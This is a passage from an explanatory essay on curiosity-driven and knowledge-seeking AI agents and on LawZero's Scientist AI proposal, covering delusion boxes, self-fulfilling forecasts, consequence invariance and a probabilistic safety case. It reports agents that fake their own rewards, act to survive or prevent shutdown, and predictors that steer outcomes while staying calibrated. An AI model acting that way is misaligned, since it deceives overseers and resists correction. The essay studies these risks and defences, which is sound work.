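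The agent can also calculate the same figures by taking the unpredictability of the result and subtracting whatever would remain if it already knew which theory was true. That remainder is due to chance, and the agent can learn nothing from it.

| Observation | Unpredictability of the result | Part due to chance | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experiment | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
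| A fair coin toss | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| A screen showing one of eight images at random | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 |

On average, the agent learns less each time it repeats the experiment. After one positive result, a second run has an expected information gain of only 0.21 bits, because the result will probably be positive again. The expected total can't exceed the 1 bit of uncertainty the agent started with, however many times it repeats the experiment. A result can also leave the agent less certain. If the second run is negative, the agent's credences return to 0.5 and its uncertainty returns to 1 bit.

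### Agents that seek knowledge

The theory of purely curious agents starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent developed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but researchers use it to study what an ideal agent would do.

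In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) objected that AIXI is not fully autonomous, because a "teacher" has to define its tasks by giving it rewards. He proposed an agent that needs no teacher and whose goal is to explore its entire world as well as possible. It seeks observations to which it had assigned low probability, to rule out as many possible environments as it can.

Suppose the agent has eight equally likely maps of a building, and four of them show a wall behind a certain door. Opening the door rules out half the maps whatever is behind it, so the agent gains 1 bit of information. If all eight maps agree about what is there, the agent learns nothing by opening the door. In a world without chance, the agent can be unsure what it will see only if its hypotheses disagree, so improbable observations are always informative.

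This connection fails when outcomes are random. Orseau told Muehlhauser in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* that the 2011 agent may mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever. In the table above, it would prefer the screen of random images to the experiment because it would count 3 bits for the screen and 1 for the experiment.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, solved this problem by making the agent maximise expected information gain. The agent ignores the screen because every hypothesis gives the eight images the same probabilities, so seeing one doesn't change its credences. They also proved that the agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. A reward-seeking agent has no such guarantee, since it may never find out what is behind a door it considers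 unpromising.

The 2013 agent also avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. According to Orseau, every observation in such a trap would be the same whatever the agent did, so it would have nothing more to learn. For example, suppose that pulling a lever would settle a question worth 1 bit but lock the agent in an empty room for good. Each day, the agent could instead run a 0.53-bit experiment on a new question. An agent that looked only one day ahead would pull the lever. One that looked two days ahead would run an experiment first, planning to pull the lever the next day, but would then postpone it again for the same reason.

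An agent rewarded only for predicting its observations correctly might walk into the empty room, where prediction is easy. Its goal is to have no surprises left, which is different from the goal of continuing to find things out. The same problem arose for the forecaster who could improve their accuracy by making the weather more predictable.

### Agents that can falsify their own senses

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what AIXI-like agents would do if they could tamper with their own inputs. They imagined that an agent could program a "delusion box", placed between it and the rest of the world, to replace what it would otherwise observe. They compared four agents that differed in what they maximised and how far ahead they looked.

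The reward-seeking agent programs the box to report the maximum reward, which is 1 at every step. Let q be its credence that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it would expect without using the box. Using the box is worth at least q, since it yields 1 if it exists. Not using it is worth at most qr + (1 − q), even if the agent would get the maximum reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

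q > qr + (1 − q), or q > 1/(2 − r)

If it would otherwise expect an average reward of 0.5, a credence above two-thirds is enough.

The goal-seeking agent's goal is defined by its observations, so it uses the box to show itself the shortest series of observations that counts as success. The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to show itself a sequence it can predict perfectly. Both agents stop observing the real world. The reward-seeking agent does not have to, because it can falsify the reward and leave its other observations unchanged.

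The knowledge-seeking agent may use the box briefly to learn about it, but it doesn't keep using it. The agent already knows whatever it programs the box to display, and while it watches the display it learns nothing about the more complicated world outside. Orseau explains in the interview that rewards are easy to fake, unlike knowledge.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agents' code, so that the agents could in effect die.

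| Agent | What it does with the box | What it does when its code is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Sets its reward to the maximum | Acts as if its only aim were to survive |
| Goal-seeking | Fakes the observations that count as success | May secure its safety before using the box, or pursue the goal in the real world |
| Prediction-seeking | Shows itself a predictable sequence | Is torn between watching for danger and predicting well |
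| Knowledge-seeking | Does not keep using it | Protects its code so that it can continue to learn |

A reward-seeking agent with a box has all the reward it can get, and can lose it only if something changes its code. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case, the best policy for this agent is identical to the best policy for an agent designed only to survive. The knowledge-seeking agent also has to survive, but it would learn nothing by sitting safely in a corner. Ring and Orseau describe the knowledge-seeking agent as "somewhat more timorous" under the threat of death. They mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways for the goal-seeking agent to reach safety, and a knowledge-seeking agent could use these too.

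Most of these arguments are informal, and they concern ideal agents with unlimited computing power. The claim that knowledge cannot be faked is also less secure for real systems. A program that was rewarded each time its credences moved, and could erase its own memory, might earn the same reward repeatedly by forgetting a fact and relearning it. An ideal agent would have no reason to do this because it evaluates the plan using what it knows now. But a program trained by trial and error doesn't evaluate plans this way, and could learn to do it.

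### Pure learners in a maze

In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), Aslanides, Leike and Hutter built small versions of these agents and ran them in simulated mazes. The main maze was a 10-by-10 grid of tiles. One tile was a dispenser, which gave an agent standing on it 100 points with a probability of 0.75 at each step. The agents could see only whether the tiles next to them were walls. They planned six steps ahead by simulating possible futures. The researchers averaged the results over 50 runs.

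Three of the agents were not rewarded for points. Two of them, versions of the 2011 design, sought improbable observations, and the third maximised information gain. In one set of runs, these agents started with the layout of the maze and had to learn only where the dispenser was. Once they found it, they had nothing left to learn. The two older designs then stayed beside the dispenser because its irregular payouts were the only thing they couldn't predict. The third agent wandered at random because every action now had zero value for it, and so it explored slightly more of the maze.

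The difference was much larger when the agents also had to learn the layout. In one run, the agent that maximised information gain found the dispenser early, ignored it, and had explored more than 90% of the maze by step 440. Anyone who assumed that it was designed to maximise points would have thought it was giving up an average of 75 per step to explore.

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) describes two experiments. In one, a tile produced random observations. The older designs became stuck watching it, while the agent that maximised information gain explored normally. In the other, a tile let a reward-seeking agent modify itself so that everything it observed carried the maximum reward. The agent first looked for the dispenser, but went straight to the tile once it was within the six steps the agent could plan ahead. Afterwards the agent did nothing useful, much as Ring and Orseau had predicted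 of an agent with a delusion box.

The reward-seeking agents in these experiments also explored, but sometimes not enough. In a larger maze, one settled for a poor dispenser and never found the better one. A design called BayesExp corrects this by combining the two kinds of agent. It explores for a while as a pure learner would whenever the expected information gain is above a threshold, and otherwise it collects reward. The threshold falls over time, so even small gains eventually justify exploring. While BayesExp explores, its behavior is indistinguishable from that of an agent with no practical goal.

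### Curiosity in video games

Keeping track of every possible environment is feasible in a small maze but not in a video game. Researchers who wanted neural networks to explore therefore needed a substitute for information gain that took less computation, and they often used the error in the network's own predictions. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak et al., 2017) trained agents to play Super Mario Bros. and VizDoom by rewarding them more the worse they predicted the results of their actions. The agents had to predict only those features of the scene that helped to identify which action they had taken, so that they would not chase irrelevant details such as leaves moving in the wind.

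*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda et al., 2018) describes agents trained in 54 environments with only this kind of reward. Many of them still did well at the games, although the score was not part of their reward. One reason is that dying sends a player back to the opening scene, which the agent has seen many times and can easily predict, so it earns little reward there and learns to stay alive.

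The researchers also put a television in a three-dimensional maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random image. The agent stayed in front of the television, which greatly slowed its progress through the maze. Focusing on the effects of the agent's own actions doesn't prevent this, because the agent's action causes the noise. Prediction error measures how unpredictable a result is, including the part due to chance, so these agents had the same weakness as Orseau's 2011 design.

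Whether these agents are goal-directed after training is less clear. The agents in the small mazes make a new plan at every step by comparing what different actions would teach them. But a trained network may simply repeat actions that used to bring surprises, as a starling may choose early news because doing so helped its ancestors find food. If researchers froze the network and let it play the same level a thousand times, it might run to the right each time even though it had nothing left to learn there. It would then be following habits formed by a reward for learning rather than acting in order to learn.

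### AutoDiscovery

More recently, researchers have applied the same idea to language models that do science. Most such systems still start with a research question from a user. But *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) calls for a research programme to turn aims such as understanding, curiosity and surprise into objectives a computer can calculate. AutoDiscovery, presented in 2025 by researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the Allen Institute for AI, already does this for surprise. Its user supplies a dataset but no question.

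Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, in *AUTODISCOVERY*, describe a cycle with four stages.

1. A language model proposes a hypothesis about the data and an experiment to test it. One dataset covers hurricanes, and an example of a hypothesis is that hurricanes with more feminine names do a different amount of damage.
2. Other copies of the model write and run the code for the analysis, correct any errors and interpret the results.
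3. The system asks the model several times whether the hypothesis is true, both without the results and with them, and uses the answers to estimate how far the results shifted its credence.
4. A search program uses the outcome to decide which earlier hypothesis to build on next.

Suppose the system asks the model ten times without the results and ten times with them. The model answers "true" eight times without the results and once with them. The system adds one imaginary "true" and one imaginary "false" to avoid extreme estimates, so the initial credence is 9/12, or 0.75. It then pools all the answers to get a later credence of 10/22, or about 0.45. This counts as a surprise because the credence has crossed 0.5. If the model had answered "true" three times with the results, the later credence would have been 12/22, or about 0.55, and the search program would have received no reward.

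The reward therefore differs from expected information gain, which would also reward a shift from 0.6 to 0.95. It is closer to the reward of someone who must judge each hypothesis true or false and gets a point whenever the evidence changes their judgment.

The search program arranges the hypotheses in a tree, where each new one builds on the results along its branch. To choose where to continue, it adds two numbers for each branch, the share of its hypotheses that have been surprising and a bonus for branches it has rarely visited:

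score = (surprises in the branch) / (visits to the branch) + C · √(2 log(visits to the parent) / (visits to the branch))

A larger constant C makes the program explore more widely. The program looks for areas where the model has been wrong before, and doesn't calculate in advance what an experiment is likely to teach.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the system on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with a limit of 500 hypotheses per dataset. It found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods, and came first on 17 of the 21 datasets. Its rate of discovery hardly fell as the search went on, while the other methods slowed down.

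They also asked people with advanced degrees in science or engineering to judge hypotheses from versions of the system with different rewards:

| Reward for the search | Hypotheses that surprised people | People's rating for interest | People's rating for usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the model's credence | 67% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model says it is surprised | 11% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model says the hypothesis is interesting | 15% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
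| Model says the hypothesis is useful | 21% | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Changes in the model's answers predicted what would surprise people much better than directly prompting the model for a judgment did. But the surprising hypotheses were no more useful or interesting than the others. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that usefulness and interest are too subjective to measure well this way.

A search for surprises may also favour errors. If a researcher tests 500 false hypotheses with the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about 25 will appear to be true by chance, and these flukes will be among the most surprising results. An ideal learner would allow for this, just as it ignores a screen of random images. AutoDiscovery relies on the language model to be sceptical enough. Annotators who checked 175 experiments on one dataset judged that about 98% were valid tests and that the code carried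 them out faithfully, but a valid test that is carried out faithfully can still produce a fluke.

In AutoDiscovery, the learner, the seeker and the beneficiary are separate. The credences belong to the language model, but after the search its findings remain only in the record of results. The search program selects hypotheses because they tend to produce surprises, so it is goal-directed in the sense defined earlier, though only in a simple way. The scientists who supply the data want the findings and may have practical uses for them.

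### Whether curiosity is an adequate reply

An agent rewarded only for learning doesn't acquire a practical goal from its designers, though they often have one. Designers who add curiosity to a game-playing program usually want it to play better, so someone defending the claim that information seeking presupposes a practical goal could say that the designers supply that goal. But the agent that maximised information gain in the maze continued to explore after it had found the dispenser, and it would have done so whatever its designers hoped to gain. Its goal concerns only its own credences, so it is a counterexample to the fourth step of the argument, as the curious person counting windows was.

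Whether an agent's goal is practical or epistemic affects what it does once it has learned everything. A pure learner is then indifferent between all its options, whereas an agent that had been learning in order to collect points would now collect them. The defender could also point out that an agent's credences are themselves part of the world, stored in a computer's memory, but this difference in behavior would remain.

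A reward-seeking agent has to divide its time between exploring and using what it knows, but a pure learner only has to explore. Orseau also concludes that this "unifies epistemic rationality and instrumental rationality". That seems too strong. Aslanides and colleagues note that their knowledge-seeking agents differ from the corresponding reward-seeking agent only in what they maximise. All of them update their credences by the same rule, which preserves the separation between goals and evidence that Kelly defended for people.

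So a system can seek information without a practical goal, but it wouldn't necessarily be safe, because even a pure learner needs working sensors, energy and time. Suppose an agent expects to learn 0.5 bits a day for the next 1,000 days, or 500 bits in total. If there is a 1% chance that someone will switch it off tomorrow, it would lose about 5 bits on average. It would therefore give up almost ten days of learning to remove that risk. An agent that expected to go on learning for 100,000 days would give up almost 1,000. The more there is to learn, the more such an agent would do to avoid interruption, even though it doesn't value survival for its own sake.

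A pure learner also places no value on other people's lives. Testing how much weight a bridge can bear gives the same information whether or not there are people on it, so the agent would prefer an empty bridge only if the deaths would leave it less to learn later. It has some reason to preserve complicated things, because it can't study what it has destroyed. Ring and Orseau note that it is interested in every part of its environment, unlike the agents that delude themselves, and for this reason they recommend it as perhaps the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. But its interest in people would do little to protect them, because it might learn by harming them, as researchers learn by dissecting laboratory animals.

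The person counting windows was less worrying because they wanted to answer only one question and could stop once they had. Orseau's agents are rewarded for learning everything they can about their world. An epistemic goal can therefore be much more demanding than a modest practical one, such as keeping a room at 20 degrees. How far a system will go depends on how much it takes to meet its goal, how far ahead it plans and what it can do, as well as on whether the goal is practical.

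None of the programs described here could do much harm in pursuit of knowledge. The agents in the mazes looked only six steps ahead, and AutoDiscovery analyses data it is given. The game-playing agents avoided death only because it returned them to a familiar scene, and would presumably have sought it out if it had led somewhere new. The need to survive would matter for a system that understood it could be switched off, could plan far enough ahead to see what it would lose, and had some means of preventing the shutdown. Rewarding such a system only for learning would not be enough to make it harmless. Designers who want a machine to choose informative experiments without protecting itself, as those of Scientist AI do, have to restrict how it pursues information as well as the purpose for which it seeks it.

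## Scientist AI, a system designed not to want answers

A machine rewarded for learning might resist being switched off, because it could then no longer learn. One way to avoid this is to build a machine that answers questions without being curious. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed such a system, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, now leads its development at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal.

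The proposal relies on the link between goals and information seeking, but in the opposite direction from the argument examined so far. A system with no goals should have no reason to look for evidence.

### Intelligence without the rest of agency

The 2025 design has two components. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data. An inference machine then answers questions by estimating probabilities, such as the probability that a drug works or that a proposed action would hurt someone. Scientists could use the system as a tool, and developers could use it as a guardrail that checks the actions of less trustworthy AI systems.

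Bengio and his co-authors treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on three things. Affordances are the actions a system can take. A bathroom scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is a tendency to prefer some outcomes and favour behaviour that leads to them. Intelligence is the ability to learn and reason. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview of the project by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, calls these the three pillars of agency and argues that removing any one makes a system much less dangerous. LawZero wants to keep the intelligence and limit the other two.

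Limiting the actions available to an AI system provides only partial protection, because even a system that just answers questions can influence whoever reads the answers. Bengio and colleagues note that AI systems confined to an isolated computer can still affect the world through their human operators. The safety of Scientist AI therefore depends mainly on its having no goals.

### Why fitting data need not create a goal

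Fornasiere and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another when all else is equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. They say that a classifier trained on log likelihood, which rewards it for giving high probability to what was observed, is not goal-directed, because that objective follows naturally from making observations. But if its designers gave one class double weight, it would have a preference.

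The umbrella example shows what the double weight does. Suppose it rained on 30% of the days in a weather record, and a program has to fit one credence to all of them. Training on log likelihood leads it to 0.3. If its designers double the penalty for errors on wet days, it settles on

(2 × 0.3) / (2 × 0.3 + 0.7) ≈ 0.46

The owner of the good umbrella should carry it whenever their credence in rain is above 0.4, so anyone who trusted the second program would carry it every day. The program distorts the odds in the same way as someone who especially dislikes getting wet and lets this affect their forecasts, even though it can't make it rain and doesn't favour rain.

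Log likelihood is not completely neutral either, because it amounts to the logarithmic score, which gives extra weight to decisions about very likely or very unlikely events. A program with enough data and computing power would reach the same credences under any strictly proper scoring rule, but a more limited program has to tolerate some errors, and the rule affects which ones. This bias affects where the program is accurate, but does not give it a reason to change the world.

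Text creates a more serious problem, because people write it for their own purposes. A program that learns to continue human writing may learn to imitate how people flatter and deceive others or protect themselves. LawZero's remedy, "contextualization", is to record most text as something that somebody said. "The Earth is flat" becomes a record that a particular source made that claim at a particular time. The system separately estimates the probability that the Earth is flat, using all its evidence. If the internet filled up with flat-Earth claims, the system would learn more about the people making them without necessarily assigning the claims a higher probability.

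### Designing experiments without wanting the results

In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues argue that a system can design good experiments without human-like agency, because probabilistic predictions can be turned into experimental designs. One part of their system proposes experiments, and another estimates expected information gain, which it learns to do from simulated outcomes.

Simulation can stand in for real experiments because the system already has theories about what would happen. To train an estimator, a program could repeat these steps many times:

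1. Pick a theory at random, with probability equal to the credence in it.
2. Simulate the result of an experiment if that theory were true.
3. Work out how much the result would reduce uncertainty about which theory is correct.
4. Adjust the estimator so that its output for that experiment moves closer to this figure.

The agent that had seen one positive result could expect to gain only 0.21 bits from repeating the experiment. In simulation, another positive result comes up 82% of the time and reduces the agent's uncertainty by 0.37 bits, while a negative one increases it by 0.53 bits. The estimator should settle on the weighted average of these changes, the same 0.21 bits, without anyone running the experiment.

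The generator could then learn to propose experiments that the estimator rates highly. It would resemble the agents rewarded only for learning, but those agents earned their reward by finding things out, so they had a reason to make sure their experiments took place. The generator would earn the same reward whether or not anyone carried out its proposal. Choosing proposals for their ratings is a limited kind of goal-directedness, but the generator would gain nothing by persuading a laboratory to run the experiment.

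People would still make most of the important decisions. A high expected information gain shows that an experiment would help distinguish between theories, but not that the difference matters or that the experiment is affordable or safe. Researchers would have to choose the question and the budget. They could ask the system how likely each proposal was to cause harm, as they would when using it as a guardrail, but they would have to decide how much risk to accept. They would also have to run the experiment or have another machine run it.

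### Two theories and no test

LawZero's overview describes a more passive system. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, it doesn't perform experiments or want to understand anything beyond what it can deduce from past data. If two theories fit the data equally well, it averages their predictions. They say it has "no drive to resolve uncertainty through intervention in the world", and that users have no way to give it one.

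Suppose one theory implies that a drug cures 90% of patients and another implies 10%. If the system assigns each theory a credence of 0.5, it predicts a 50% chance that the next patient will be cured. This is the right answer given the evidence, and the system has nothing more to do.

A hospital might see things differently. If a cure is worth 1 and the side effects do 0.6 of harm, treating a patient has an expected value of −0.1, so on current evidence the hospital should not use the drug. But if it tries the drug on one patient and that patient recovers, the credence in the more favourable theory rises to 0.9 and the next patient's chance of a cure rises to 0.82. Treating each later patient would then be worth 0.22. The first patient has a 0.5 chance of recovering, so if the hospital expects another 1,000 patients, the trial is worth about 0.5 × 0.22 × 1,000 = 110, for an expected loss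 of 0.1.

The system could calculate all these figures if someone asked. The trial is valuable because the hospital has patients to treat, so the practical goal belongs to the hospital. The 2025 scheme and the later overview are therefore compatible, as long as a user can ask which experiment would be most informative without giving the system any stake in whether that experiment is run. The risk is that nobody will ask. A prediction of 50% alone does not show whether the uncertainty comes from chance, which the hospital can't reduce, or from two theories that a single trial could help to distinguish.

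### How accuracy can become a practical goal

A system that aims to be accurate may be harmful, because it can improve its accuracy by changing what it is trying to predict. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and also wants to predict the result. The footballer can predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly on purpose.

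The incentive is stronger for a system that aims for accuracy over a long period. Consider a system that forecasts every day whether a bridge will be congested. If each outcome is equally likely, its expected squared error is 0.25 a day. But it could announce that congestion is certain, in terms so alarming that the city closes the bridge for good. That forecast would be wrong, with the worst possible error of 1, but every later forecast could be perfect because a closed bridge is never congested. Over the next 1,000 days, the system would reduce its total expected error by 250.

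The system's goal concerns only the accuracy of its own credences, so the goal is still epistemic under the definitions used here. But the system's behavior is hard to distinguish from that of a system whose goal is to have the bridge closed. A system that aims for a high average score on whatever questions come up in the future can gain by making those questions easier, whereas the person counting windows wanted the answer to a fixed question and could not get it by bricking the windows up.

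LawZero's first defence is to train the system only on a fixed set of past observations. No forecast can change whether it rained last year, so the system cannot improve its score on last year's weather by influencing the world. Training also scores each answer only on its accuracy for the current question, so the system never gets credit for a bad answer today that makes tomorrow easier to predict.

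Short-sightedness is not enough, because a single forecast can also make itself true. Suppose a bank will survive if people trust it, but a prediction of failure would cause its customers to withdraw their money. The chance that it fails might depend on the published forecast as follows:

| Published probability of failure | Actual chance of failure | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.048 |
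| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.290 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.130 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.010 |

A system that chose its answer to minimise its error would publish 0.99 and destroy the bank, even if it looked no further ahead than this forecast. The answer would be perfectly calibrated, so checking the system's accuracy would not expose the problem.

### Asking what would happen after each answer

LawZero's remedy is to ask about possible answers separately. During training, the question takes the form: if you were to output 0.30, what would be the probability that the bank fails? The correct reply is 0.50, whatever the system might otherwise have answered. The system is scored only on whether it fills in the middle column of the table correctly, and it has no opportunity to choose a row. A separate condition applies to the answer that the finished system publishes, which should remain correct after its own publication.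 Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, write this condition on a published answer q as

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃ = q))

Here Q is the trained predictor, x is the context and y is the event in question. The expression do(Q̃ = q) means that somebody sets the published answer to q, regardless of the predictor's own estimate. An answer is consistent if it meets the condition. In the table, 0.05 and 0.99 are consistent, but 0.30 is not, because publishing it would make the chance of failure 0.50.

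Something still has to choose between the consistent answers. LawZero gives this job to a "scaffold", which is ordinary code around the predictor, and requires it to use explicit criteria that people can inspect. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest picking the consistent answer that commits least about the future, a criterion that ignores consequences. In this example, the scaffold would choose 0.05, because it leaves more uncertainty than 0.99. But if the consistent answers were 0.01 and 0.95, the scaffold would choose 0.95 and ruin the bank. The 2026 paper also allows the scaffold to prefer the answer that is less likely to cause harm. That would save the bank in both cases, but it gives the scaffold a practical goal. LawZero accepts this because the goal would be written in code that people could read and change.

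Getting the counterfactual answers right is harder. If a forecaster publishes 0.05, nobody observes what would have happened after 0.99, so nobody can check most of the middle column directly against data. Fornasiere and colleagues call accurate evaluation of these counterfactuals an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small, artificial cases in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. What a system learned from such cases might not apply to a bank, an election or a war.

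### Consequence invariance

The general principle behind these measures is consequence invariance, which means that no signal about a prediction's downstream effects reaches the predictor during training. Developers must not reward a predictor because people liked its answers or because its forecasts led to good policies. They also must not release several versions saved during training and keep the one that did best. They can include records of what happened after a prediction in the data for a new predictor, but only as evidence about the world.

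The predictor can still answer questions about consequences. It may learn that a certain announcement would cause a bank run, just as it may learn that a certain drug causes headaches. But it must not receive any reward for causing or preventing the bank run.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition based on symmetry. Imagine swapping possible futures with one another, in a way that leaves the past unchanged and that the system's initial probabilities cannot detect. If σ is such a swap, a consequence-invariant predictor must satisfy

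Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

It must give the same answer to a question and to its counterpart in the swapped future. The paper proves that the ideal target of training, the credences that result from updating correctly on the data, has this property.

The paper illustrates the definition with a marker that starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. The chance that it moves right equals the published forecast, provided the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in this range is therefore correct once published. A predictor with a hidden preference for position 10 could steer the marker towards it by publishing 3/4 whenever the marker was below 10 and 1/4 whenever it was above, and its forecasts would still be perfectly calibrated.

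Swapping left and right rules out the predictor that favours 10. If a predictor gives a 3/4 chance of moving right from position 5, it must also give a 3/4 chance of moving left from position −5, but this one pushes right from both positions.

But, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, the same swap cannot rule out a predictor that steers the marker towards 0, since 0 is its own mirror image. Such a predictor would publish 1/4 when the marker was to the right of 0 and 3/4 when it was to the left. Whenever the marker was away from 0, the predictor's expected squared error would be 0.19, instead of the 0.25 it would get by publishing 1/2. So the symmetry rules out a preference for one side, but it still allows the predictor to make the marker's movements more predictable.

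Curiosity may pass this test in the same way. Someone who wants to know whether a drug works may not care which answer is true, so swapping a future in which it works with one in which it doesn't would not change their wish to find out. A predictor that phrased its answers to encourage a trial could therefore pass too. Excluding it would require another swap, between futures with a trial and futures without one. LawZero's separate rule against rewarding consequences would also help, because training would never reward the predictor for bringing a trial about. Bengio and colleagues leave the exact relationship between this rule and the mathematical definition to future work.

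### How the safety case works

Training might accidentally produce a predictor that behaves as if it had a goal, even without a reward for pursuing one. The 2026 paper tries to set an upper limit on the probability of this. It counts a predictor as dangerous if its answers would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than an acceptable amount, even after a guardrail has withheld answers that appear too risky.

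In LawZero's example of the guardrail, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin, and the predictor estimates a 55% chance. Before releasing this answer, the scaffold has the predictor estimate the probability of a harmful outcome with and without the release. If releasing the answer would add too much risk, the scaffold withholds it. To get past this check, a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm, and for many harms it would have to do so repeatedly.

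The argument starts with a neural network whose settings are random, and groups possible predictors by how far they are from the ideal credences. Let R be the largest proportion of dangerous predictors in any group before training. Let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that proportion. Then at every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If at most one in a trillion predictors in any group was dangerous at the start, and training could multiply this by at most 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous one would be at most one in a billion. The proof is short, and the result depends almost entirely on whether C and R are actually small.

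Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a predictor that monitors a mental-health chatbot and would have to miss 100 dangerous messages to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the proportion making all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They add that this is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence.

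A neural network's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. One misunderstanding, such as treating every gently worded message as safe, could cause all 10,000 mistakes at once. If 1% of predictors had that misunderstanding, at least 1% would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors would be much less rare if the relevant errors matched common ways for a network to go wrong.

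Consequence invariance is the paper's main reason for claiming that C is small. If training gives no information about which predictors would cause harm, it can favour dangerous ones only by accident. This is plausible, but training might still favour them strongly by accident. According to the paper, neither C nor R can be calculated directly in practice. Researchers could look for dangerous predictors at each level of accuracy. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

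The safety case also depends on the predictor honestly reporting what it has learned. Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved the problem of getting a network to report everything it knows, since some of its knowledge might never appear in its statements. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the work as a formal case resting on assumptions rather than an absolute guarantee. The case covers hidden goals in the predictor but not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger systems built around the predictor.

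### Whether a passive predictor can compete

An appendix to the safety case considers the objection that a system which just waits for data might fall behind, because competitive AI systems have to run experiments, ask well-chosen questions and adapt to what they learn.

Choosing one's own evidence can greatly reduce how much of it is needed. Suppose a drug becomes toxic above some threshold, and there are 1,024 equally likely places where the threshold could be. A researcher who always tests the dose in the middle of the remaining range will find it in ten tests, since each test eliminates half the possibilities. A researcher who sees only the results of tests at random doses would need around 1,500 of them on average, because the doses just below and just above the threshold must both come up. If active systems had this advantage in every field, no developer would choose a passive one for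 safety alone.

But most of the advantage comes from having well-chosen evidence, no matter who chose it. A predictor that received the results of the researcher's ten tests would learn as much from them as the researcher did. Bengio and colleagues answer the objection by separating prediction from action. People or code in the scaffold could choose tests, search databases and run simulations, then pass the results to the predictor as more evidence.

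Under the Scientist AI proposal, the system may use a tool only to improve its answer to the current question, and the tool's results must not train the predictor to steer the world. If a learned component chooses the tools, it should be judged by how much closer the predictions get to the ideal credences, which would give it an epistemic goal instead of a practical one. The proposal leaves the design of an actual tool-using system to later work.

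This reply shows that a passive predictor need not be ignorant, but not that the whole arrangement would be fast or cheap enough. Having a person approve every experiment would add little delay to a drug trial that takes a year, but much more to software research, where a program might run thousands of tests in a day. Removing the person would save that time by giving the scaffold more freedom.

The cost of training is another obstacle. Bengio told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that making an AI honest only requires changing its training objective and how its data are processed. The safety case, however, requires training to start from a network with random settings, because an existing language model might already have learned to imitate human goals. LawZero would therefore have to repeat much of the expensive training that other companies have already paid for. Bengio and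 colleagues suggest adapting existing models as an experiment, which could show whether the method makes them more honest, but the mathematical argument would not cover the adapted models.

### Programs that act on the predictions

Another objection is that a predictor with no goals can easily become part of a system that has them. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described how a user could do this by asking the predictor which action would best achieve some goal, carrying it out, reporting what happened and asking again. A short program could replace the user. To make the system seek information, the program would only have to list possible experiments, ask the predictor which had the highest expected information gain, run that one and repeat with the new data.

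Such a program would be a modest version of the agents that Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter designed to maximise information gain. If it could plan far enough ahead, it would have the same reasons as those agents to protect itself from interruption, even though its predictor had none. Bengio and colleagues accept that the whole system may be agentic even if the predictor is not. LawZero is now researching agentic versions, so the objection applies to systems it may build.

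LawZero replies that the agency would be visible. In an ordinary AI agent, the goal may be hidden among billions of numbers that nobody knows how to read. Here it would be in the program, where an inspector could see that it maximised information gain and could add a limit on cost, a list of forbidden experiments or a date on which to stop. The predictor could also estimate the harm from each experiment without favouring the program's goal. These are advantages over asking an agent to judge its own plans, but they depend on people imposing the limits, because an instruction to learn as much as possible doesn't become safer just by being readable.

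Checking each action separately may also miss the combined danger of many actions. Suppose the guardrail allows any action that raises the log-odds of a disaster by less than 0.01, which means multiplying the odds by less than about 1.01. If 1,000 actions each came close to this limit and their effects added up, the odds would rise by a factor of about 22,000, turning a one-in-a-million chance of disaster into a chance of about 2%. Bengio and colleagues recognise that many acceptable answers could combine in this way, and they have to assume in their safety case that the total remains within bounds. They suggest giving the system a fixed budget of risk to divide among its actions. A program that runs thousands of experiments would use up this budget much sooner than a scientist who asks the predictor an occasional question.

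## Language models choosing questions and experiments in controlled tests

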